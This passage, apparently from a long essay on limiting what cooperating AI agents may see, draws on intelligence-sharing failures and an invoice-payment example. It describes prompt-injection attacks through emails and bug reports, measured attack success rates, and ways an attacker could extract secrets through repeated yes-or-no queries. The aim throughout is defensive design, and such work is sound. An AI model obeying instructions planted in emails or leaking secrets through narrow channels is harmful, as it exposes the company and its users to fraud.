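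A filter that reads only the email has even less context. The same invitation to reply is harmless if the user has asked the agent to answer emails but a problem if the user has asked only for a summary, and the filter has no access to the user's request. Two commercial-grade filters from Meta also scored close to chance on the simpler job of separating emails that claimed authority from those that did not, with 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The claims were in the text, so missing context doesn't explain these scores. The filters look for the typical wording of an attack, and these emails read like ordinary business messages.

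### Approvals an agent cannot check

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also make a more general argument about judgement. An employee emails an agent to ask for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. Whether the agent should pay depends on whether that is true, which it cannot tell from the email alone.

Let p be the probability that the agent pays when it sees this email. Because it sees the same thing in both cases, p has to be the same in both:

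- If the approval is real, the agent wrongly refuses with probability 1 − p.
- If the approval is invented, the agent wrongly pays with probability p.

If nothing in an agent's context separates genuine payment requests from false ones, it will pay both at the same rate. An agent that pays 90% of the time wrongly refuses 10% of genuine requests and wrongly pays 90% of false ones, so the two error rates add up to 100%. A more capable model can choose a better payment rate for the stakes involved, but it can't reduce that total.

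Strict isolation amounts to setting p to zero. The agent never pays on a false approval, or on a genuine one that arrives by email. This is why Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that cutting an agent off from outside content makes it less useful even when the isolation works as intended. Much of what an agent reads at work, including approvals, cancellations and corrections, is supposed to change what it does.

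To tell the two cases apart, the agent needs information that differs between them. It could ask the head of department, look for the approval in the company's records, or require a digital signature that proves who sent the message. Each check verifies only some claims. A signature shows that the head of department wrote the email, for instance, but not that the trip took place.

The paper's title claims more than this argument proves. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the theorem does not show that an agent will always face two cases it can't tell apart, since that depends on the checks available to it. A company that records every approval in one system could make such cases rare for refunds. They would be harder to avoid for an assistant that deals with strangers on all kinds of business, which is the sort of agent the two researchers expect to become more common.

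### Caution under limited context

An agent that sees only part of a task cannot judge the purpose of the whole. Developers can respond by training it to act cautiously when it may be missing something. Anthropic takes this approach in its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The January 2026 version notes that Claude often cannot verify who it is talking to, understand the broader situation or remember earlier conversations, and that it may therefore need to be unusually careful when the stakes are high. If Claude has doubts about a task, the constitution favours raising concerns, asking for further authorisation or declining the task, rather than taking drastic action on its own. It also says that the best time to stop and check with a person is usually just before a potentially destructive step.

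The clerk's note about the phone call shows the effect of such caution. Suppose clerks dial the number in the register half the time and the number in the email the other half. A request with a note then has a 34% chance of being fraudulent. An agent that trusts every note loses an average of 27 per request, while a cautious agent that holds them all earns 0. An agent that asks which number the clerk dialled, and pays only if it was the one in the register, earns about 3 per request before the cost of asking.

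An agent can avoid the loss of 27 through general caution alone. To earn the 3, it must ask a specific question, so it has to recognise that the phone number the clerk dialled matters and have someone to ask. The company could remove the need to ask by adding a field for that number to the note.

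## Whether the lessons of intelligence failures apply to AI

The official reviews of September 2001 and of Iraq's weapons suggest an argument against restricting what AI agents know:

1. Compartments caused the failures that the reviews describe.
2. They did so by keeping information from people who needed it.
3. Context boundaries keep information from AI agents in the same way.
4. Sharing more widely costs less than the failures it prevents.

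If all four premises are true, a company should let its agents see much more than a strict need-to-know rule allows, but each premise needs qualification.

### Did compartments cause the failures?

Anyone who reviews a disaster already knows which facts mattered. Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) showed that before the Japanese attack in 1941, the relevant intelligence was spread across several government agencies. Security rules kept some of it from being passed on, and bureaucracy delayed some. The rest got lost among signals that Japan would advance southward or into Siberia. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight* begins with her warning that a signal becomes clear only after the disaster.

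Analysts in 2001 also had to deal with a lot of noise. Richard Clarke, a White House adviser on terrorism, told the Commission that there were tens of thousands of warnings of terrorist threats, and probably hundreds of thousands. Suppose an analyst had received 100,000 warnings, ten of which concerned the real plot. A method that picked out 90% of the relevant warnings and only 1% of the others would have left about 1,009 to investigate, of which nine mattered. Sharing everything would have given the analyst the relevant warnings without making them easy to recognise.

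Richard Betts (1978) argues in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that no reorganisation can prevent intelligence failures, because evidence is ambiguous and leaders often dismiss correct estimates. He notes that Israel's commanders thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when it came. The chief of staff had lost his credibility over the false alarm in May, so he couldn't persuade his colleagues when he was right. In *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, Wirtz (2024) takes from Betts's work the proposition that accurate signals always exist somewhere before a major failure. If so, a review will nearly always find a fact that someone failed to pass on, but finding it doesn't by itself show that passing it on would have helped.

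The 9/11 Commission had similar doubts. It blamed failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management, and treated poor information sharing as one part of bad management. It thought putting Hazmi and Mihdhar on a watchlist would probably not, by itself, have prevented the attacks. Neither man was one of the pilots, and al Qaeda had adapted when other operatives failed to enter the country.

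The Commission also listed ten missed opportunities to disrupt the plot. Five were mainly failures to share information with another agency, and one was the lack of a plan for following the men. In the other four, officials failed to recognise or connect information they already had. For example, Zacarias Moussaoui was arrested after his behaviour at a Minnesota flight school aroused suspicion. In late August 2001, the CIA's leaders received a briefing on the arrest headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". The briefing had no effect because nobody had worked out beforehand that flight training could be a sign of a plot to use aircraft as weapons.

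But hindsight doesn't explain everything, since "Mary", the FBI analyst who reread the Kuala Lumpur files, understood what they meant three weeks before the attacks. Secrecy also limited how many people thought about the problem. Military papers on al Qaeda travelled in a red ziplock package that many generals and admirals lacked the clearance to open. A few of them might have asked questions that nobody else had, though a review can't establish that.

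Compartments therefore contributed to the failures of 2001, but it is uncertain whether removing them would have stopped the attacks. They contributed less to the American errors over Iraq. The WMD Commission wrote in its chapter *Information sharing* that sharing was not central to that failure, despite exceptions such as the early doubts about Curveball. The British dossier better supports the premise, because a deliberate restriction kept a report from the experts best able to judge it.

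### Rivalry, careers and legal caution

Agencies sometimes withheld information for reasons that had little to do with protecting it. The WMD Commission complained that agencies behaved as though they owned the intelligence they collected. It disliked even the word "sharing", which suggests that an agency owns the information and is free to refuse. Like the 9/11 Commission, it found that officials had to answer for security failures but not for failures to share.

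The agencies' structure made this worse. Advocates of sharing and advocates of security usually reported to different managers, whose chains of command met only near the top. Minor disputes never rose that far, so nobody settled them, and the major ones reached senior managers who had little time to study them.

Some failures involved no missing information. In December 1998, George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, wrote in a memo about al Qaeda, "We are at war." A deputy faxed it to the heads of the major intelligence agencies. The director of the NSA thought it applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was meant for the other agencies.

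Some intelligence failures happened because people were protecting their careers or agencies. A company's own AI agents have neither to protect. But in HiddenBench, groups of agents that had a common goal and could talk freely still scored about 50 points lower than single agents with all the facts. Dividing information can therefore cause failures even without rivalry.

The same incentives can affect the people who decide what an agent is allowed to see. If a security manager could lose their job over a leaked fraud file, but nobody would trace a mistaken payment to the agent not having that file, the manager's best choice is to withhold it from the agent. The WMD Commission recommended putting one office in charge of both sharing and security, and that would make sense for a company's agents too.

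### Differences between agents and officials

A person who learns a secret can't unlearn it. SIS restricted the report on Iraqi weapons partly because every reader would learn that the new source existed. With an AI planning agent, a company can start a copy, show it the fraud file and one invoice, have it answer "pay" or "hold", and then delete it. The original agent benefits from the file without reading it.

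The answers still disclose something, as the payment dates did in the earlier example of a supplier under investigation. The company would have to limit the questions as well as delete the copies.

A company can also repeat a decision with more context. It can take 1,000 old invoices whose outcomes it knows, run them with and without the fraud file, and count the decisions that change. This measures the file's effect on that system's decisions, although it is weak evidence about kinds of fraud missing from the sample. Historians can't rerun the summer of 2001 with the Cole investigators knowing about Mihdhar's visa, so they can't settle the argument about what that knowledge would have changed.

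Complete logs would settle other disputes. Two officials disagree about whether anyone warned the CIA's deputy director in person about Curveball, and the evidence is their conflicting memories. Software can record everything that enters an agent's context and every tool call the agent makes. The log shows what information the agent had, but not which parts influenced its decision. It also contains every secret that any agent read, including those shown to copies the company has since deleted, so it needs at least as much protection as the fraud file.

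In another respect, AI agents are worse off than officials, who pick things up by accident even when they work in compartments. In December 1999, Americans learned of the terrorist arrests from the television news, and Mary reread old files in her free time. A subagent that starts with one message has no news or colleagues to learn from. If the message omits a fact and the subagent can't ask for it, it has no other way to find out.

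Giving a single agent all the information would avoid this, but then one successful attack would expose all of it. Suppose that losing all of a company's secrets would do 100 units of harm, and that an attacker has a 1% chance per year of taking control of any given agent.

| Arrangement | Expected loss per year |
| --- | --- |
| One agent holds every secret | 1% × 100 = 1 |
| Ten agents hold a tenth each, and attackers can reach all of them | 10 × 1% × 10 = 1 |
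| Ten agents hold a tenth each, and attackers can reach only one | 1% × 10 = 0.1 |

Dividing secrets among agents makes losing all of them much less likely, but it lowers the average loss only if some agents are harder to attack than others, or if leaking the secrets together does more damage than leaking them separately. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so an attack that works on one may work on all of them. Most of the benefit comes from keeping secrets away from the agents that read strangers' messages.

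### What happened when the government shared more

After 2001, the US government made far more information available across agencies. Much of it was on SIPRNet, a Defense Department network for information classified up to Secret. According to *Joint Statement for the Record* (Takai and Ferguson, 2011), the network had 400,000 to 500,000 users in the department alone, who could search it much as they would search the web.

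Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst at a base in Iraq, was one of them. According to the Army's appeals court in *United States v. Manning*, she copied reports of military incidents, 700 assessments of Guantanamo detainees and about 250,000 diplomatic cables. She carried the files out on CDs and sent many to WikiLeaks, which published them. A court-martial sentenced her to 35 years in prison, and President Obama commuted the sentence in 2017.

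A need-to-know rule would have protected some of this material but not all. Manning's job included plotting the incident reports on maps, so she had to be able to read them. Her job presumably did not require the cable she looked up about a dispute between Iceland, Britain and the Netherlands, which she knew interested WikiLeaks.

The Defense Department had accepted this danger knowingly. Ferguson told a Senate committee "We took a risk," explaining that the aim was to let military forces reach any database (Route Fifty, *DOD need for info-sharing speed backfired with WikiLeaks*, 2011). The State Department reacted by cutting SIPRNet users off from its cable database, but it kept the database on a more restricted network and continued to send cables to more than 65 agencies. *Statement of Ambassador Patrick Kennedy* (2011) also describes a possible search tool that would show cleared staff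 a cable's subject line but not its text, so that they could request cables they would not otherwise have known about.

The Defense Department concentrated on preventing copying, and disabled writing to discs and other removable media on about 88% of its SIPRNet computers. Takai and Ferguson also promised stronger access controls, but warned that an intelligence analyst would still need "enormous amounts of data" to do the job.

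Blocking the ways information can leave could work even better for AI agents than for people. Manning could carry a disc to her quarters, but an agent can release information only through its messages, its tools and the files it writes. If a company controls those tightly, it can let the agent read more.

Some senators feared that the government would overreact. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Joseph Lieberman*, Lieberman (2011) said that cutting back on sharing would be "putting an ax to a problem that requires a scalpel". He credited sharing with successes against the Taliban and al Qaeda in Iraq. His domestic example is weaker, because it began when a chemical supplier reported suspicious purchases to the FBI, not when one agency opened its files to another.

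President Obama's response, *Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011), kept the policy of sharing classified information immediately with authorised users. It also required agencies to run programmes to detect insiders who might leak, and set up a task force to develop standards for auditing and monitoring users. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the order added that agencies were matching each user's access to their role.

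These reforms did not stop Jack Teixeira, a computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, who began posting classified information on the chat platform Discord in about February 2022. He had access to a Top Secret network so that he could maintain it, but he did not need to read the intelligence on it to do that work. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) found that people in his unit had confused access to a system with a need to know what was on it. The unit also had no controls on what the night shift printed.

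The unit had also encouraged its computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings to help them understand why their work mattered. The Inspector General called this "know your why" effort improper because it gave the staff more classified detail than they needed and made it harder to question what anyone was reading. Feynman had made a case similar to the unit's for telling the soldiers at Los Alamos what their calculations were for. Those soldiers used the explanation to invent better methods, but a technician can maintain a network without knowing where foreign troops are.

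Too little sharing also contributed to this leak. Colleagues noticed Teixeira's interest in intelligence four times, and three people who should have given security officials the full details deliberately did not. Investigators had also found negative information in his background check, but nobody passed it to his unit. The Inspector General thought the unit might have acted sooner if it had known. A judge later sentenced Teixeira to 15 years in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*).

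After his arrest, the Department of Defense (2023) ordered its components outside the intelligence community to check whether everyone with access to compartmented information still needed it. A Pentagon review found no systemic problem, but it did find that the number of people and facilities with access to sensitive information had grown steadily, Bertuca (2023) reported in *DOD working new information security policies following leak*.

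No one can say whether wider sharing has prevented more harm than it has caused. The September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, but no one knows how many attacks sharing has prevented since. The harm from the leaks is also hard to measure. Takai and Ferguson said that WikiLeaks had endangered people who cooperated with the United States, and that the full impact might not be clear for some time.

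Even if the answer is favourable for people, it might not be for AI agents. Manning was one of more than 400,000 users, most of whom presumably never leaked anything. An attack on an agent differs from a leak by an insider, but the lowest success rate in the public prompt injection competition was 0.5%. At that rate, an attacker would need about 200 attempts on average, and could make them by email. Giving secrets to an agent that reads strangers' messages is therefore much riskier than giving them to a typical cleared official.

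### Training agents to work together

The cost of dividing information might shrink as developers train models to cooperate. In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (Epoch AI, August 2025), Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain predicted that this training would replace the detailed instructions that most multi-agent systems then relied on. Anthropic, for example, had specified the agents' roles and how many subagents to start in its Claude Research system. Ho and Denain expected models to learn for themselves how to divide a task and when to share what they had found.

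They argued that developers had a strong reason to try dividing tasks among agents. Claude Research had outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's own test, though it used 3.75 times as many tokens. They acknowledged that the large gains come on tasks whose parts need little shared context. They believed that most economically relevant tasks could be divided into such parts, but called the actual share an open problem.

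Training could recover only part of the capability lost by restricting information. In Arrow's example of the two managers, the best result was worth 1.8 with full information and 1.6 with divided information. If two untrained agents achieved only 1.2, training them to cooperate better could recover up to 0.4, but not the last 0.2, because neither agent can act on a number it isn't allowed to see.

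More capable agents could lose more from a boundary, because they would have made better use of the withheld information. In tests of CaMeL, more capable models tended to lose less, perhaps because a stronger model that must plan before seeing any data can plan for more possibilities. But even a stronger model can't make up for a missing fact it has no way to infer.

Training for cooperation might also make agents worse at keeping secrets. If developers reward a team only for finishing its task, the agents may learn to pass on anything useful, including secrets. If developers also penalise sharing too much but not sharing too little, the agents would probably learn the same caution as the officials in 2001, so developers would have to penalise both.

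Epoch AI also expects that agents from different companies may eventually have to deal with one another despite competing interests. Rivalry would then affect AI systems too, and training each company's own agents to work well together would not remove it.

### The argument that remains

The reviews can't be used to estimate how much capability a context boundary would take away from a company's AI agents, because they examined a few disasters in organisations very different from a group of agents. But they show that officials can follow a reasonable rule and still withhold an important fact, when they can't foresee who will need that fact or don't understand what it means. This problem doesn't depend on rivalry or human psychology, and a designer who chooses an agent's context in advance has it too.

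This is a reason to test boundaries and to give agents a way to ask for more information, but not to show every agent everything. Wide access is easiest to justify for an agent that strangers can't influence and that can release very little information. In the invoice system, that could be a checking agent that reads the fraud file, receives only verified details of each invoice, and can answer only "pay" or "hold".

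## How to choose what each agent may see

A company that restricts what its agents can see has to decide, for each agent, which information is useful enough to justify the risk of sharing it. It also has to choose where to divide the work between agents, how information will pass between them, and what an agent can do when it needs information nobody expected it to need.

### Comparing value with risk

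Let V be the value of an item to an agent's task, L the harm a leak would do, and p the amount by which giving the agent the item raises the chance of a leak. The company should withhold the item when

p × L > V

For the planning agent, the supplier's history was worth 9 per invoice when one invoice in ten was fraudulent. Suppose a leak of that history would cost the company 5,000. The company should then share the history if access adds less than a 0.18% chance of a leak per invoice (9 ÷ 5,000). At 0.1%, the expected loss is 5, so the company should share it. At 0.2%, the expected loss is 10, so the company should withhold it. Nobody can measure the added chance of a leak that finely, but the company only has to judge whether it is above or below 0.18%.

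Whether an agent should see an item depends on the agent as well as the item. The reading agent doesn't decide whether to pay, so the history barely helps it, and even a small risk from sharing the history outweighs the benefit.

Applying the 5,000 loss to each invoice separately assumes that each leak does new harm, as it would if each invoice exposed a different supplier's history. But if 1,000 invoices all expose the same file, the company can lose that secret only once. With a 0.1% chance of a leak per invoice, the chance of losing it is 63%, so the total expected loss is about 3,160 instead of 5,000. The company also has to value items in groups, because items that look worthless separately can be valuable together, as with the two coins.

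Sharing the history and withholding it are not the only choices. Software could instead answer one question for the planning agent: does this account match the supplier's record? Genuine suppliers sometimes change banks, and some fraudulent invoices show the right account. Suppose the answer is yes for 95% of genuine invoices and 5% of fraudulent ones. An agent that pays only after a yes earns

0.9 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.05 × 100 = 8.05

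which is 89% of what the history was worth. A leaked yes or no reveals little, so suppose it would cost only 50.

| What the planning agent gets | Value per invoice | Harm from a leak | Net value at 0.1% risk | Net value at 0.2% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The whole history | 9 | 5,000 | 4 | −1 |
| Whether the account matches | 8.05 | 50 | 8.00 | 7.95 |

The yes-or-no answer is the best choice at both levels of risk, even the one where sharing the history is better than withholding it. So the company should compare every form in which it could release the information and choose the one with the highest V − p × L.

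However, several answers together can reveal a value that the agent isn't allowed to see. Suppose an attacker controls an agent that can ask whether a supplier's credit limit is above any figure it chooses. Each answer halves the range, so 20 questions are enough to find a limit anywhere up to a million. Asking whether an account number matches is safer, because each wrong guess rules out only one of 100 million eight-digit numbers. The company can make this safer still by having the software take the number directly from the invoice, so that the agent can't choose which number to check.

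### Where to divide the work

A boundary does least damage where little information needs to cross it. Herbert Simon described systems with such places in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called them nearly decomposable, meaning that the connections within their parts are much stronger than those between them. One of his examples was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperatures even out within a room in hours but across the building in days, so in the short run each room's temperature changes almost independently.

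The computer scientist David Parnas applied a similar idea to software in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). He compared two designs for a program that produces an index. One had a module for each processing step, such as reading the lines or sorting them. In the other, each module hid a design decision from the rest, such as how the program stores its lines. A change to the storage method would affect every module in the first design but only one in the second. Parnas called the second approach information hiding. It was meant to make programs easier to change, but it also reduces the information each module needs about the others.

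Anthropic similarly advises dividing work among agents by the context it needs instead of by job title. In one experiment, subagents with the roles of planner, implementer, tester and reviewer used more tokens coordinating than doing the work. An agent that writes a feature should usually write the tests too, because its context already includes the reasons behind the code.

Anthropic's examples of good boundaries between agents are research into separate markets, software components with a well-defined interface, and checks that require only running tests and reporting the results. Its examples of bad boundaries are successive phases of the same work, components that need constant back-and-forth, and tasks whose agents must keep their understanding of the work in sync.

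Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, makes a similar argument from a single programming session. Two of the four subagents had different tasks in the same area of the code, so each had to learn the same architecture and testing conventions before starting. Garg proposes "cognitive locality", which means grouping tasks that need the same understanding. The orchestrator also took in too much when it checked on a running subagent, loading tens of thousands of tokens of raw transcript that stayed in its context. Garg had no detailed token counts and relied partly on the orchestrator's own account, so the session illustrates these problems but can't show how large they are.

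Security can require a boundary where this advice would rule one out. Reading an invoice and deciding whether to pay it are successive phases of one job, but the company separates them because strangers write the emails. It has to accept that boundary and carefully design how information passes between the two agents. But it has no security reason to split purchase orders and price disputes between agents just because different departments handle them.

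Sometimes a single division serves both purposes. The company could start a new planning agent for each invoice and give it only that supplier's records. The agent would lose little, because most of the information relevant to an invoice concerns its supplier, and an attack through one invoice could reach only that supplier's records. However, the agent would miss a fraud that targets several suppliers unless the company gave it warnings from outside those records.

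### Ways across a boundary

Intelligence services deal with this problem through tearline reports. The full report, including details of sources and methods, appears above a marked line. The text below the line gives the substance in a form the agency can share with readers who have lower clearances. The name comes from the idea of tearing the page at that line.

Readers of the lower part learn what the agency believes but not how it found out. That can be dangerous, as in the Curveball case, where readers often couldn't tell whether similar reports came from one person or several. A tearline for agents should therefore include a rating of the source's reliability and a code that stays the same across that source's reports. But a reader who collects enough reports with the same code may be able to identify the source.

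A company can choose among several ways of passing information to an agent.

| Method | What the receiving agent loses | What can still get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free-text summary | Whatever the writer considered unimportant | Secrets in the wording and planted instructions |
| Fixed-format fields | Anything without a field | False values, and a little secret information in each choice |
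| Yes-or-no answer | Reasons, degrees and anything nobody asked about | Up to one bit per answer |
| Trusted intermediary | The chance to examine the evidence itself | Releases made by mistake, or everything if an attacker controls the intermediary |
| Temporary access on request | Time, and anything it doesn't know to ask for | The whole item, while the agent has it |

Even a very short summary can be useful to an agent that is not allowed to see the original text. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested a pair of agents on 232 software bugs. Only the first agent could read the bug report, which might contain planted instructions, and only the second could change the code. When the two could not communicate, the second agent fixed none of the bugs. When the first could send it up to 100 characters at each step, it fixed 62.5%, compared with 61.2% for an unprotected agent. The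 planted instructions succeeded 97.0% of the time against the unprotected agent and never against the pair.

The hints could be short because the agent writing them could see everything the other agent had done and sent only what was missing. This avoids some guesswork about what the recipient needs, but the agent that reads untrusted text must then see the recipient's context. In the invoice system, that would expose the supplier register to the reading agent.

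Short hints can still carry attacks. As Hu, Jacob and colleagues raised the hint limit from 50 to 200 characters, the agents became more useful but easier to attack. An attack designed for the 100-character system succeeded in 11 of the 232 cases, even though a detector screened every hint. The limit applies to each step, so a 40-step run with a 100-character limit could carry 4,000 characters.

Fixed-format fields remove free text altogether. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list pass from the agent that reads untrusted text to the agent that acts. In their shopping system, the agent that buys things never reads a product review. Another agent scores each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is, and the buying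 agent sees the median of each score. In their bug-fixing system, the fields include the type of bug, the file number and the line numbers where the suspect code starts and ends. Planted instructions never succeeded against the shopping, calendar or bug-fixing systems the researchers built this way.

The buying agent loses the reasons behind the scores. A review saying that a kettle looks ugly and one saying that it caught fire might both score 1. An attacker can still supply false information, which Jacob and colleagues' defence does not try to prevent. One fake review hardly changes a median score, but the invoice system often has only one email to rely on.

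*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) points out that fixed fields can also leak secrets. A field with N options can carry up to log₂ N bits. A form with eight categories, four levels of severity and a ticket number up to about a million can carry 3 + 2 + 20 = 25 bits, enough to single out one person among 33 million. That is still much less than the 650 or more bits that 100 characters of keyboard text can carry.

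A trusted intermediary, such as the data minimiser proposed by Zhang and colleagues, can judge each release individually. But an intermediary that holds all the secrets is an attractive target, and it may not understand why another agent needs a piece of information. SIS was in a similar position when it kept its report from the weapons experts. If the company knows the question in advance, ordinary software is a better intermediary than a model, because a planted instruction can't make it answer a different one.

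Temporary access helps with needs that nobody predicted. When APPA, the system that Kravchenko and colleagues built, refuses an action, it shows the agent what would make the action acceptable. The agent might have to complete an earlier step, get approval, or have software clean the data. It can also start a temporary copy of itself that reads the untrusted material and returns only fixed fields. An approval can come from a rule, a person or another model, and it covers only one exact call.

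APPA completed 88% of runs on 20 corporate tasks, each repeated ten times with the model GPT-5.6 Luna. Completion fell to 35% when the researchers removed the suggested remedies, and to 56.5% when they removed the temporary copies instead. No attack succeeded in any of the three setups, so the remedies and copies improved performance without any measured loss of security. The tasks deliberately tested recovery from refusals, so the effect would probably be smaller in ordinary work.

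*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) cites an Anthropic finding that users accepted about 93% of permission prompts. A company would therefore do better to use fixed rules for routine requests and ask people only about unusual ones.

### Fixed access and access set for each task

An agent's task often arrives as text, so software can use it to set permissions for that task alone, whereas an employee usually gets a fixed set of permissions that covers everything the job might involve.

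Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, compared these approaches on 100 tasks from an invented company with six departments. The system had 15 permissions, such as reading a database or emailing outsiders, each weighted by risk. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions cut the weighted exposure by 27.9% compared with granting all 15. Adding a small model that predicted the required permissions from the task description increased the reduction to 84.4%.

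However, the combined system denied at least one necessary permission in 23% of tasks. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should do this in fewer than 10%, and no tested setting met that limit. The 84.4% also includes permissions removed by mistake, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. These mistakes cause delays if agents can request missing permissions, but otherwise nearly a quarter of the tasks may fail.

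Some restrictions would block fewer legitimate tasks if software applied them during the work instead of beforehand. Noyan also tested rules against dangerous pairs of permissions, such as reading uploaded files and contacting outside websites. The rules blocked 57 legitimate tasks when applied to each department's full permissions before work began. In 56 of them, the agent would never have used both permissions in the forbidden pair. A rule that acted only when an agent tried to use the second permission should let those 56 tasks proceed, though Noyan didn't test this with working agents.

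A task may not have a single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found competing minimum sets for 29.8–33.3% of tasks using Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's interface to its online services, and for 3.2% of tasks using Google's. The competing sets always allowed different operations. A company can't use least privilege to choose between them, so it has to compare the harm each could do. Official risk levels may not be enough for this comparison, since Microsoft's scale gives the same level to a permission that reaches 355 access points and one that reaches 11.

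Testing can reveal unnecessary permissions. In *Aletheia*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) remove the permissions requested in a coding agent's rule files one at a time and check whether the result still passes its tests. If two permissions can replace each other, each will look unnecessary when removed alone, as with the two files that contained the same fraud warning. A company that trims access this way should therefore test again after each removal.

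Access also has to differ between agents working on the same task. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) notes that one policy for the whole task can't give two agents different authority. The request "pay today's invoices" requires reading email and moving money, but no single agent needs to do both.

IntentCap, the system in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, controls which source may supply each detail of an action. The user's request supplies the goal and the permitted destinations, workflow instructions supply the procedure, and files and earlier results supply data. The tool's description defines what a call can contain. Text from a PDF can therefore fill a spreadsheet cell but can't determine where the agent sends the spreadsheet.

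A model proposes a lease, a short-lived permission for a particular action, and ordinary software checks it. The lease can narrow what the user authorised but never widen it, and a subagent receives only part of its parent's authority. In a replay of 3,746 security-sensitive events, the checker accepted no unsafe actions. It also covered all 3,813 legitimate actions in another set. When the researchers treated all four sources as one, the checker accepted 94% of the events it should have refused.

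These results show that distinguishing between sources affects the checker's decisions, but replayed events can't show how often a working agent would finish its tasks. The paper also leaves several tests for later, including tests of complete attacks, the delay caused by checking, and attempts to fool the software that labels the sources.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PAuth, which has each online service work out exactly which call the user's request implies. Suppose a user asks to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from a Chase account. If Citi provides a signed balance of $400, Chase will accept a payment of $100 to Citi but will ask the user about one of $101. In the paper's test, PAuth allowed all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls. It assumes that requests are unambiguous. Each service also has to read the request, so limiting what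 the agent can do may require telling more organisations what the user wants.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) tested live decisions by five small models that had read planted instructions. Each decision was tested once with broad permissions and once with permissions limited to the task. With broad permissions, between 8.9% and 37.8% of decisions caused a harmful action, depending on the model. With limited permissions, none did, and the permission check blocked no permitted requests. But Hagverdiyev chose the permissions by hand for each scenario, which avoids the prediction errors that Noyan found. After a refusal, the models continued safely in 54% to 100% of cases, but doing nothing more could count as safe, so these figures do not measure how often the models finished the task.

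Training can also reduce the access an agent tries to use. Tu and Tu trained a small model on tasks that rewarded finishing the job without unnecessary authority. Its rate of safe success on held-out tasks rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. But on an outside test with its usual instructions, the trained model chose overly powerful tools 45.0% of the time, compared with 45.2% before training. Tu and Tu therefore recommend such training to supplement enforced permissions.

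### When the task changes

Suppose that halfway through the day's invoices, the head of accounts asks the planning agent to tell suppliers whose payments are on hold when they will be paid. A system that predicted permissions from the original request would probably not have included permission to send email. In Noyan's design, the agent would then have to get that permission from the user or fail.

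With IntentCap, the new message can authorise a new lease because it comes from the user, while the same request in a supplier's email can't. PAuth likewise sends any call outside the original request back to the user. This protects the company from an attacker who invents a new task, but it also delays an agent that discovers a genuine need while working.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes a system that chooses which tools to show the agent at each step. It shows a tool for sending email only when the task requires it and a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. If no available step can confirm the recipient, the system withholds the tool and asks for help. The results depended on a setting that controls how strongly the system avoids risky tools. With a suitable setting, it completed all 182 test tasks, and none of the planted instructions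 triggered the action they requested. A poor setting blocked half the tasks that required authorisation. The protection fails if untrusted text can record a confirmation by itself.

Changing an agent's permissions doesn't remove information it has already read. A planning agent that knows why each payment is on hold might reveal the reasons when writing to suppliers. The company should have a new agent write to them, and give it the suppliers' names and payment dates but not the planning agent's history. A copy of the planning agent wouldn't solve the problem because it would start with the same confidential information.

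### The three invoice agents

For each agent, the company can list the decisions the agent makes and the information that could change them, then choose the form of release with the highest V − p × L.

The reading agent only has to turn an email into fields, so it sees that email and its attachments but not the supplier register, payment history or fraud file. The fields include the supplier's name, order number, amount and account number, whether the email requests a new account, and how urgent the request is. An attacker could make the agent report an urgent request as ordinary, so the planning agent should treat reported urgency as a warning but never assume a request is safer because it was reported as ordinary.

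The company starts a new planning agent for each invoice and gives it the checked fields, the relevant purchase order and the answer about whether the account matches. It also gives the agent a tearline from the fraud file, a warning that someone has recently impersonated suppliers and asked for urgent payment to new accounts. The company leaves out the affected suppliers' names and how it discovered the fraud. With this information, the planning agent has good reason to hold the suspicious invoice from the long-standing supplier.

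The account fails to match on 14% of invoices, and about a third of those are genuine. Letting the planning agent read the supplier's history in these cases would allow it to pay the genuine ones, which is worth 0.045 × 10 = 0.45 per invoice processed. With a 0.1% chance of a leak each time it reads a history, the expected loss is

0.14 × 0.001 × 5,000 = 0.70

so the company should refuse. Suppose a temporary checking agent could read the history and the checked fields, answer only "pay" or "hold", and have just a 0.01% chance of leaking the history. The expected loss would fall to 0.07, and the company should allow the check. Access on request is worthwhile here only if the agent that gets the history has almost no way to release it.

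The paying agent receives a supplier number, an amount, a date and permission to make that one payment. Software looks up the account number in the supplier register, so no account number from an email reaches the payment tool. The paying agent has nothing to interpret or decide, so the company could replace it with ordinary software.

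## How to detect that an agent is failing for lack of information

The access rules for the three invoice agents are based on predictions about what each agent will need, and some of those predictions will be wrong. The agents are poorly placed to report these mistakes. Nothing in the planning agent's context shows that a fraud warning was withheld, so an invoice that needed the warning looks like any other. The security officer who withheld the warning knows it exists but never sees the invoices. Detecting the mistake requires someone who can see both the warning and the invoices, or a test that gives an agent both.

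### Four outcomes of missing information

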